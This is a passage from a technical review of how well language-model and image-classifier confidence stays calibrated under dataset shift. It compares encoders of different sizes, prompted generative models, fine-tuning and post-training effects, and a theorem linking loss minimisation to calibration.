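In the same table, Tiny trained on MNLI and BERT-base trained on SNLI both answered about 70% of the questions correctly, but Tiny's ECE was half that of BERT-base. So suitable training data mattered more for calibration here than a 27-fold difference in model size.

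### How accuracy affects the comparison

Trained on SNLI, the smallest model, Tiny, was right only 47.7% of the time on MNLI, where guessing among three classes would give about 33%. A less accurate model has more room for overconfidence. If a model were always fully confident, its ECE would equal its error rate, which was 52.3% for Tiny and 30.1% for BERT-base. Tiny's actual ECE was 38% of that maximum and BERT-base's was 24%. Tiny's ECE was therefore 2.7 times BERT-base's in absolute terms, but 1.6 times as large relative to the maximum.

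Assuming again that the models were overconfident at every confidence level, Tiny's average confidence on MNLI was about 67% and BERT-base's was about 77%. On SNLI their confidences had been close to their accuracies of 82% and 89%, so both fell by roughly similar amounts, somewhere between 10 and 17 points. But Tiny's accuracy fell by 34 points and BERT-base's by only 19. BERT-base was better calibrated on MNLI mainly because it stayed more accurate, whereas on HellaSWAG it was better calibrated than the small networks because its confidence fell.

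The two studies also suggest that pretraining alone doesn't keep a compact encoder well calibrated. DA and the Small BERT had almost the same accuracy on MNLI (57.1% and 57.6%), but DA's ECE was 8.79 and the Small BERT's was 14.55. This comparison is rough because the fine-tuning differed between the studies, but BERT-base had an ECE of about 7 in both, so the set-up is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

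### Why the Twitter test separates the models so little

Size made much less difference on the tweets. After training on Quora, Tiny had an ECE of 8.89 and BERT-base had 7.59, while the second-smallest model had the highest, 10.03. These gaps are too small to interpret with confidence. Desai and Durrett reported 8.51 for BERT on the same pair of datasets, compared with Dan and Roth's 7.59. This difference between two laboratories fine-tuning the same model is almost as large as the 1.3 points between the smallest and largest models, or the 1.2 points between RoBERTa and ESIM.

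The change of source also had little effect on accuracy. BERT-base was 87.4% accurate on tweets after training on Quora and 88.8% after training on tweets. Its ECE was 5.73 even when it was trained on tweets, so about three quarters of its calibration error after training on Quora was present without any shift. Tiny was slightly more accurate on tweets after training on Quora, possibly because the Quora training set is nearly eight times as large.

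Differences in labeling may explain part of the remaining error. According to Desai and Durrett, the Twitter dataset labels two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, whereas the Quora dataset pairs questions with the same meaning. Two tweets can link to the same news story and say different things about it, so the change from Quora to Twitter is partly a concept shift.

### Base and large versions of five encoders

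The largest model Dan and Roth tested was BERT-base. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) tested whether increasing the size further still helps. They compared base and large versions of five encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The base versions have 109 million to 140 million parameters, and the large ones have 335 million to 350 million. Each result is an average over six training runs.

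One of the three shifts Xiao and colleagues tested was again SWAG to HellaSWAG. For sentiment, they trained the models on IMDb film reviews and tested them on Yelp restaurant reviews. For language inference, they reversed the earlier direction, training on MNLI's many genres and testing on SNLI's captions.

On the shifted data, the large versions were better calibrated than their base versions. On familiar data they were slightly worse, except on SWAG, where they were significantly better. The agreement across five encoders and three tasks makes it less likely that Dan and Roth's result was specific to BERT or to training on captions. But the large versions also made fewer mistakes, and across the models a lower error rate on shifted data went with a lower ECE. As in the earlier studies, this makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of accuracy.

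Differences other than size also mattered. Among the base versions, XLNet's ECE rose most under shift, while ELECTRA's was the lowest or close to it on every task. ELECTRA was also the least likely to assign higher confidence to a wrong answer than to a right one. It is pretrained on an unusual task, detecting words that another model has replaced.

Ensembles helped these encoders less than they had helped the image networks that Ovadia and colleagues studied. Averaging five fine-tuned models reduced ECE less than temperature scaling or dropout did. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the five models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

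Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, say their finding somewhat contradicts the views that larger models are better calibrated and that pretraining improves calibration. They focus on overconfidence, including models' confidence in their wrong answers, which ECE doesn't measure directly.

### Newer encoders

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) suggests that encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa are no longer suitable baselines for natural language inference on out-of-distribution data. Developers still use encoders where speed and cost matter, and several 2026 studies measured the calibration of encoders under shift. None repeats Dan and Roth's design of training models of several sizes on one dataset and testing them on another.

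The test closest in method comes from Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. They fine-tuned two encoders based on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Average ECE rose from 12.9 on posts from the training dataset to 22.6 on the other datasets for one encoder, and from 13.4 to 19.5 for the other. The Brier score also worsened, from 0.305 to 0.527 for the first encoder and from 0.308 to 0.443 for the second.

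These errors are large even without a shift. SNLI has about 549,000 training examples, while nine of the ten emotion datasets have fewer than 4,300. Some of the test sets are also small (the smallest has 163 posts), which inflates ECE. The shift combines differences in label frequency and label definition. The share of posts labelled "fear" ranges from 0.2% to 9.6%, and one dataset counts many different positive emotions as joy. Calibration still degrades with these encoders, but both are the base size, so the results can't show whether a larger encoder would do better.

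Simple changes to the text can also degrade calibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested Laya, a 421-million-parameter model built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Putting the text in capital letters cut Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE from 17.0 to 26.0. A fine-tuned model, Maya-v1, was still 75% accurate on the capitalised text, but its ECE rose from 5.6 to 20.2.

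*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) examined label shift by resampling test examples to change the class frequencies. Under the strongest shift, ECE rose for every system on four of the five datasets. DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters, was the most stable system on three. This is some evidence in favour of a large encoder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

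The only recent test across a wide range of model sizes suggests the opposite. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained six encoders related to ModernBERT on hundreds of thousands of questions from many tasks. Each question listed possible answers, and the encoder gave each answer a probability. Stekel then tested the encoders on 209 tasks from an outside benchmark, 145 of which used sources absent from the training data.

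| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 42.8% | 6.9 | 0.603 |
| 32 million | 44.8% | 12.5 | 0.610 |
| 68 million | 46.6% | 13.3 | 0.595 |
| 150 million | 47.5% | 17.4 | 0.617 |
| 400 million | 51.0% | 16.4 | 0.593 |
| 1 billion | 53.9% | 19.1 | 0.579 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 32.8% | 3.8 | 0.616 |

Accuracy rose with encoder size, but ECE nearly tripled. Binning is unlikely to explain the increase, because all six accuracies are close enough to 50% that chance errors should be about the same size for each encoder. On the 145 unfamiliar tasks, all six encoders were overconfident, and none had a better Brier score than assigning equal probabilities would have given.

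These results differ from Dan and Roth's in how much confidence rose along with accuracy. If the encoders were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose 23 points, from about 50% in the smallest to 73% in the largest, while accuracy rose 11 points. Between Tiny and BERT-base on MNLI, confidence rose only about 10 points while accuracy rose 22. A larger model is better calibrated under shift only when its accuracy rises more than its confidence.

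Stekel's test is harsher because a new task can differ from the training data more than a new source of sentences does. Besides size, the encoders differed in their training schedules, and some learned partly from the outputs of larger models. On four unfamiliar datasets from a second benchmark, ECE showed no clear trend with size, but the Brier score improved from 0.616 for the smallest encoder to 0.395 for the largest.

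Even so, the larger encoders' confidence was more useful for choosing which answers to accept. On a third set of tests, ECE rose from 7.6 for the smallest encoder to 15.8 for the largest, but the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all acceptance rates, fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Higher accuracy explains part of that fall, and Stekel reports that the larger encoders were also better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. A user who accepts a fixed share of the most confident answers would therefore do better with the largest encoder, but it would be more misleading for a user who reads 90% confidence as a 90% chance of being correct.

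## Generative language models used as classifiers

An encoder with a classification layer gives every class a probability, whereas a generative language model generates text. Anyone using a generative model as a classifier must therefore decide what to count as its confidence, and that choice affects how well calibrated the model appears.

### Four ways to read confidence

Suppose a model has to label the message "Third delay this week. Thanks a lot." as joy, sadness, anger or fear, and it answers "anger". The table shows four common ways to read its confidence, with invented numbers.

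| Method | Procedure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token | The next token is "anger" with probability 0.60, another label with 0.20 and some other word with 0.20. Rescale the four labels to add up to 1. | 0.75 |
| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True". | 0.58 |
| Agreement | Have the model explain its reasoning and then answer, 50 times. Count the most common answer, here "anger" in 46 cases. | 0.92 |
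| Stated percentage | Ask the model how sure it is. It writes "95%". | 0.95 |

If the model gives these same readings on 100 such messages and classifies 75 of them correctly, the answer-token reading is calibrated, P(True) is underconfident, and the other two are overconfident. A system that accepts answers with confidence above 0.9 would accept this answer under the two overconfident methods and reject it under the other two.

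Some of the disagreement comes from the procedure. If the model wrote only the label, the share of sampled answers that were "anger" would approach the token probability. When the model writes an explanation first, the label depends on that explanation, so this share and the token probability can differ.

The methods also disagree in practice. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.323 (a fraction, not percentage points) for one model's token probabilities on trivia questions and 0.369 for its stated percentages on the same questions. With other prompt styles, the ECE of the token probabilities ranged from 0.238 to 0.398.

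Users often can't choose freely among the methods. Piccolo and colleagues couldn't compare label probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna because its interface returns only the probability of the chosen answer. Users can always ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. They can also measure agreement among sampled answers without access to probabilities, but this multiplies the cost by the number of samples.

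### From pretraining to post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models, which have had only pretraining. The four main models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, ECE fell as model size increased in almost all cases, and fell further when the prompt included solved examples.

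The prompt format also affected calibration. The prompt listed lettered options, so each answer was a single token. Without the letters, the probability of one answer would have been split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, even for the largest model. P(True) was poorly calibrated and often stayed near 0.5 unless the prompt included solved examples, which improved its calibration.

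After pretraining, developers post-train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for responses people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, though dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. In 2023, OpenAI reported a similar effect for GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, its ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after.

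GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its confidence was about 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. The models differ in more than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Pretraining rewards calibrated probabilities, but post-training can reward certainty. Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. Pretraining minimises negative log-likelihood, a proper score, so a model does best by giving the first answer a probability of 0.6. Its average loss is then 0.673, compared with 0.696 at a probability of 0.7. If post-training gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, a model that gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second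 40% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always gives the first answer earns 0.60.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) developed the first half of this argument into a theory for longer answers. They propose that pretraining removes miscalibration that is easy to correct. For that to happen, a model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its possible answers will be distributed.

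They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each trivia or mathematics question, they drew 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, and size made no significant difference.

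Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that direct preference optimisation (DPO) may be a cause. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. DPO trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones and, unlike imitation, doesn't use a proper score.

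Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics, sometimes by making the model underconfident rather than overconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 worked solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread across different wrong ones, the model gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.6. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% and the model is severely underconfident.

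The finding that size made no difference doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, because Kadavath and colleagues used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement on open-ended ones. Small models released between the two studies also typically had far more pretraining for their size.

Post-training can lower calibration error while making confidence worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B with a variant trained by RLHF. The variant's calibration error, computed by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, was 0.325, down from 0.365. But its AUROC, the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, fell from 0.591 to 0.498. This is no better than chance, so the variant's confidence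 was useless for choosing which answers to check.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests further reasons for overconfidence after post-training. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them encourage guessing. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. This is a particular problem for P(True), in which a model judges its own answer.

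### Recent commercial models

Evidence on size is mixed for post-trained commercial models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model in each generation always had the better Brier score. The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.103) and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367), which did worse than older Gemini models. More reasoning also generally improved scores. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and 0.121 at its high one. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, these results don't show how much of the improvement was in calibration.

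*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, compared with 22.7% for the larger GPT-4o. But the larger model was worse calibrated in one result from *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), which asked models for confidence percentages as they labelled text. GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.624, compared with 0.446 for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

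Calibration can differ more between models of similar standing than between models of different sizes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for almost every answer. On 123 such answers to clean inputs, it averaged 98.5% confidence and 82.9% accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same inputs. When the test buried the relevant evidence, Fable 5 became mildly overconfident, while GPT-5.6-sol's gap between confidence and accuracy grew only from about 16 points to 17.

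Calibration errors are much larger on much harder questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 research-level mathematics problems. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the problems, for an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas assigning 10.3% to every problem would have scored 0.092. The estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Because the model was forecasting its success on open problems, the result is limited evidence about sorting text into familiar classes, but it shows that a strong model's stated confidence can stay high when its success rate falls.

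### Prompted models against fine-tuned classifiers

Piccolo and colleagues made the most direct comparison under shift, testing prompted systems on the same emotion datasets as their fine-tuned encoders. Some of these systems were "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. One of them, OpenAI Decisions, runs on GPT-6 Luna. The researchers also read label probabilities from two general-purpose Qwen models.

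The quality measure was macro-F1, which gives each emotion equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The encoders have about 0.3 billion parameters.

| System | Parameters | Macro-F1 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoders fine-tuned on the test's own dataset** | | | | |
| tabularisai | 0.3 billion | 0.72 | 0.129 | 0.305 |
| XLM-EMO | 0.3 billion | 0.69 | 0.134 | 0.308 |
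| **The same encoders fine-tuned on another dataset** | | | | |
| tabularisai | 0.3 billion | 0.55 | 0.226 | 0.527 |
| XLM-EMO | 0.3 billion | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.443 |
| **Prompted systems** | | | | |
| Jev | Undisclosed | 0.71 | 0.098 | 0.286 |
| OpenAI Decisions | Undisclosed | 0.71 | 0.090 | 0.280 |
| Strands Decider | 2 billion | 0.67 | 0.088 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.074 | 0.309 |
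| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 0.57 | 0.104 | 0.403 |

(The XLM-EMO rows average eight datasets and the others average ten.)

Every prompted system had a lower ECE than the encoders, including those fine-tuned on the dataset they were tested on. Higher accuracy can't fully explain this, because Qwen3.5-2B had about the same macro-F1 as the encoders fine-tuned on another dataset but roughly half their ECE.

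Model size may not explain the result either. The encoders made up to 20 passes through their training data, and nine of the ten training sets were small. Training this way can make a model of any size overconfident. The result therefore supports choosing a prompted system over an encoder fine-tuned on another dataset, but it doesn't show that a large model would stay calibrated after the same fine-tuning.

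With enough labelled data from the target dataset, the encoder can still be the better classifier. After fine-tuning on GoEmotions, which has 24,802 training texts, the tabularisai encoder reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 there, compared with 0.60 for Jev.

Stekel found the opposite ranking for ECE. On the benchmark of 209 tasks, all six compact encoders had lower ECE than two small language models. Those encoders were trained on many tasks, while the emotion encoders were each trained on one dataset. On four unfamiliar datasets from another benchmark, the results were mixed, and the language model Qwen3-0.6B had lower ECE than two of the encoders.

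Neither comparison includes a prompted model known to have tens of billions of parameters, so they don't establish how a compact classifier compares with a very large general-purpose model on the same shifted data. The emotion results also may not apply to other uses, such as screening messages for harmful content.

### What counts as shift when the training data are unknown

Dataset shift has a clear meaning for the emotion encoders, because the researchers chose the training dataset, but not for the prompted systems, because outsiders seldom know what is in a commercial model's training data. *OpenAI*, a review of GPT-4's transparency by the Stanford research centre CRFM, gave the model no credit for training data licences because OpenAI had not disclosed them.

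A model can look better calibrated than it would be on new data if the test set includes questions from its pretraining data. Suppose a model has 85% confidence and 65% accuracy on new questions, but 99% confidence and 99% accuracy on questions that appeared in pretraining. If 40% of the test questions appeared in pretraining, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is 12 points. For a user whose questions are all new, the gap is 20 points.

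Strands Decider had a macro-F1 of 0.65 on GoEmotions, higher than the three prompted systems that were otherwise the best. Its developers don't document the data used to train the component that produces its probabilities, so Piccolo and colleagues can't tell whether the model learned a labelling convention similar to that of GoEmotions or had seen similar data.

When a study labels a test set "out-of-domain", the label may refer to a later stage of training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used three question sets to recalibrate an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through DPO, and treated a fourth, ARC-Challenge, as out-of-domain. Before recalibration, the model's ECE was 0.195 on the first three sets and only 0.121 on ARC-Challenge. The model had not yet been trained on any of the recalibration data, so the distinction did not yet apply. ARC-Challenge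 was also easier, with 78% accuracy compared with 62%.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues has the same limitation. It predicts calibration on data like the pretraining data, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on kinds of input missing from that data. For a prompted model, reporting calibration on a named test set is safer than claiming that the model stayed calibrated under a shift.

### Fine-tuning a large model on a narrow task

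Dataset shift is easier to define after fine-tuning, at least relative to the fine-tuning data. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from a question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, mostly because they were too low.

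On Lambada, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 0.5 every time. Adding Lambada and two other tasks to the training data improved the score to 0.108. A model can still tell easy questions from hard ones on a new task even when its calibration doesn't carry over. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model had an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after the broader training.

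Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary kind of fine-tuning in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They trained Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy, then tested it on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), another set of science questions (SciQ) and questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

They compared standard fine-tuning with their own method, EUA-Cal. They had observed that calibration was best early in training, and that ECE then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. EUA-Cal therefore saves a copy of the model from that early stage. It then penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's predictions, and from probabilities based on how close each question's features are to the copy's average features for each answer class.

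| Test set | Accuracy, standard | ECE, standard | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 92.7% | 0.017 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 77.6% | 0.093 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 92.2% | 0.025 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | 73.1% | 0.125 |

After standard fine-tuning, the model's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% across the four test sets. Its average confidence was between 97% and 99% on all of them, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level. Its ECE was about 90% of its error rate on each set, close to the maximum for an overconfident model. Calibration therefore looked good on SciQ only because the model made few mistakes there.

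The change of dataset accounts for little of this. Fine-tuning had already made the model overconfident, and the overconfidence became apparent on harder questions. When Xie and colleagues tested the model on ARC-Challenge, its ECE was 0.172 after fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge and 0.183 after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. On SciQ, it was 0.064 after fine-tuning on SciQ and 0.067 after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy.

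EUA-Cal roughly halved ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about 2 points. Its average confidence fell from about 94% on ARC-Easy to 86% on CommonsenseQA, but accuracy fell further. The choice of training data mattered more here. On ARC-Challenge, ECE was 0.036 after training on that dataset and 0.093 after training on ARC-Easy. Much of the benefit on familiar data therefore did not carry over to a new dataset.

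The main comparisons don't include Llama3-8B without fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning worsened its calibration. They do show that a model with 8 billion parameters and broad pretraining can still be severely overconfident after standard fine-tuning on a narrow task.

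## Whether size, pretraining or architecture explains the difference

Large pretrained models have usually stayed better calibrated under shift than small or narrowly trained ones, but the models in most comparisons differ in several ways at once. To see how each difference could matter, let a model's gap be its average confidence minus its accuracy. Then

$$\text{gap after shift} = \text{gap before} + \text{accuracy lost} - \text{confidence lost}$$

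If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If this gap starts at 2 points and the model then loses 20 points of accuracy and 12 of confidence under shift, the gap grows to 10 points. It would have been smaller if the model had lost less accuracy, lowered its confidence more or started out underconfident. Size, pretraining and architecture could each reduce the gap in any of these ways, but only a fall in confidence shows that the model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

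### Accuracy as a confounder

Two hypothetical models are each 90% accurate and calibrated on familiar data. A shift lowers the average confidence of both to 80%, but the first model's accuracy falls to 60% and the second's only to 75%. The first is then overconfident by 20 points and the second by 5, although their confidence fell equally. The second model's lower error rate limits how overconfident it can be, as BERT-base's did compared with Tiny's on MNLI.

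To adjust Brier scores for accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's score from its error rate. If the line predicts 0.30 for a model that gets 20% of images wrong, and the model scores 0.27, its probabilities are better than expected for its accuracy. Model families still differed after this adjustment, but a family that is both very accurate and well calibrated shifts the line towards its own scores, so the method can understate that family's advantage.

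Models of equal accuracy can be compared without using the line. HellaSWAG happened to provide nearly such a comparison, because BERT was only slightly more accurate there than two small networks, and it was clearly better calibrated.

Adjusting for accuracy can also hide a benefit of pretraining. Suppose the second model above owes its extra 15 points of accuracy to pretraining. A comparison at equal accuracy would show no benefit from pretraining, yet a user who switched to the pretrained model would see overconfidence fall from 20 points to 5. The unadjusted comparison is therefore the one that user needs, while the adjusted one is for researchers who want to know whether some models' confidence follows their accuracy more closely.

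### Larger networks with and without pretraining

Roschewitz and colleagues compared the ECE of networks of different sizes trained from scratch with that of a ViT-Base that started from DINOv2's pretrained weights. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. The pretrained ViT-Base was better calibrated than the ViT-Base trained from scratch, although the two are the same size and have essentially the same architecture. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore attribute the calibration advantage of foundation models to pretraining, not size.

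This comparison shows that size isn't enough on its own. The earlier finding that doubling the width of a small image network didn't improve its calibration under shift supports this. Among pretrained models, however, Minderer and colleagues found that larger ones held up better on corrupted images, and Naganuma and Hataya found the same on unseen kinds of image.

One possible explanation for both patterns is that a large network's extra capacity can lead to the overconfidence described earlier when training images are few, but can reduce mistakes after broad pretraining, because the network then starts with features that also work on new images. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying size and pretraining together.

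"Size" can mean the number of parameters or the number and width of a model's layers. Dan and Roth also tested ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in each of its 12 layers and compresses its word vectors. It has 12 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million, but the same number of layers and the same width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each word inside the network). The table shows results on MNLI after training on SNLI, with ECE in percentage points.

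| Model | Layers | Width | Accuracy | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 256 | 56.6% | 15.61 | 36% | 12.92 |
| Medium | 8 | 512 | 63.1% | 15.43 | 42% | 9.38 |
| ALBERT | 12 | 768 | 67.1% | 8.36 | 25% | 8.13 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 69.9% | 7.25 | 24% | 4.06 |

Parameter count predicts calibration poorly here. Mini has about as many parameters as ALBERT but nearly twice the ECE, while BERT-base, with nine times ALBERT's parameters, has a similar ECE to ALBERT. Depth and width predict calibration better. Accuracy explains only part of the pattern, since ALBERT's ECE is 7 points lower than Medium's but its accuracy is only 4 points higher.

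The last column is less favourable to ALBERT. Temperature scaling, fitted on SNLI, nearly halved BERT-base's ECE on MNLI but barely changed ALBERT's. ALBERT's ECE on SNLI was already 0.86, compared with 2.70 for BERT-base, so there was almost nothing to correct. After scaling, both models had an ECE of about 1 on SNLI, but ALBERT's was twice as high as BERT-base's on MNLI. BERT-base's additional parameters may therefore have helped after all. This comparison is also less controlled than the one among the five BERT models, which share their pretraining data, because ALBERT comes from a separate project.

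### The amount and kind of pretraining data

Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models of the same design that were pretrained on very different numbers of images. They fine-tuned each model on ImageNet, applied temperature scaling and measured ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Model | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer BiT | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
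| 101-layer BiT, three times as wide | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

More data made the models more accurate, especially the larger one, but had no consistent effect on ECE. Because the models also differed in how long they were pretrained, the researchers then varied one factor at a time. The number of images still had no consistent effect on ECE when the number of training steps was fixed. Longer pretraining on a fixed number of images made the models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. For the larger BiT, the error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

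All these measurements are in-distribution, so they don't contradict the evidence that pretraining helps under shift. Two models can have the same ECE on familiar data and very different ECEs on shifted data, as the coarse and fine models did when the mix of two groups changed. More pretraining images could help a model separate kinds of input that are rare in ImageNet, and that improvement would barely show up in a test on ImageNet. But the ablation isn't evidence of this benefit.

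Satellite images are a real example of a calibration difference that appears only under shift. On the two datasets with ordinary colour images, Lehmann and colleagues measured an ECE on clean images of 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite images and 0.024 for general ones, but the gap was large under medium cloud, as described earlier. They tuned every encoder's classifier for accuracy, not calibration, so the gap comes from the encoders, though not necessarily from their pretraining.

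The kind of pretraining also matters on ordinary photographs. Minderer and colleagues found that, at a given accuracy, SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL were worse calibrated on ImageNet than ResNets pretrained with ordinary labels. The lack of labels in pretraining can't fully explain SimCLR's result, because Roschewitz and colleagues got well-calibrated models from DINOv2, which was also pretrained without labels.

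Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the breadth of pretraining data explains the difference for language models. They argue that the data are so large and varied that a model may behave as if it had been trained on each of many test sets, and they found single models that were calibrated on several test sets at once. If they are right, broad pretraining helps by making fewer inputs unfamiliar.

### What minimising the loss guarantees

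A theoretical argument also bears on size and data. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens in 80% of such cases. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 lowers the expected squared error on those cases from 0.17 to 0.16. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that this connection is exact. For a strictly proper loss $\ell$, a predictor $f$ of a yes-or-no outcome $y$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function $\kappa$ of its output lowers its expected loss:

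$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

They also prove an approximate version, in which $\kappa$ can only make gradual changes to the predictions. If no such change can lower the squared error by more than 0.0004, a smoothed form of calibration error is at most 0.02, the square root of 0.0004. This holds even if the model's predictions aren't close to the true probabilities.

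A deep network can carry out a simple correction with a few extra layers, so if training minimises the loss, few such corrections should remain to be made. Simpler models may be unable to make them. Suppose one class has values of $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, and an equally common second class has values spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve that can't follow these steps, so it is badly miscalibrated even though it minimises a proper loss.

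This account is consistent with the overconfidence of earlier image networks. They fitted small datasets perfectly, so their loss on the training data was much lower than their loss on new data, which is the loss that matters for calibration. With massive datasets, the two losses are nearly the same, especially when a language model sees most of its text only once. On this view, calibration depends on the amount of data relative to the network's capacity, not on the number of parameters.

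A companion paper, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), extends the argument from overall calibration to calibration within groups. The groups are those that a network with $k$ nodes (computing units) can identify, and the predictors are larger networks with $n$ nodes. For any tolerance $\alpha$, and for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, every $n$-node network whose squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated for those groups, with error at most $\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$.

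To prove this, suppose a $k$-node network finds a group, or a graded weighting of inputs, that has a correlation of $\beta$ with the predictor's errors. Adding $\beta$ times that network's output to the predictions lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$ and requires only $k + 2$ more nodes. So if an $n$-node network is close to the lowest loss for its size but still has a large error in some group, slightly larger networks can achieve a much lower loss. This can happen at only a few sizes, because the lowest achievable loss never rises with size and can fall by at most 1 in total.

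For example, for groups that a 100-node network can identify and a target error of 0.01, $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and the theorem allows up to 1.02 million exceptional sizes. A designer who picked a size at random from a range of 100 million would have at most about a 1% chance of choosing an exceptional one. A small penalty on network size removes all the exceptions.

This guarantee carries over to a shifted mix of inputs only if a small network can compute the density ratio. The error is then multiplied by roughly the largest value of that ratio. In the earlier two-group example, that value was 4, so an error of 0.01 would become about 0.04 at most.

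The theorem doesn't establish that large pretrained models have this protection:

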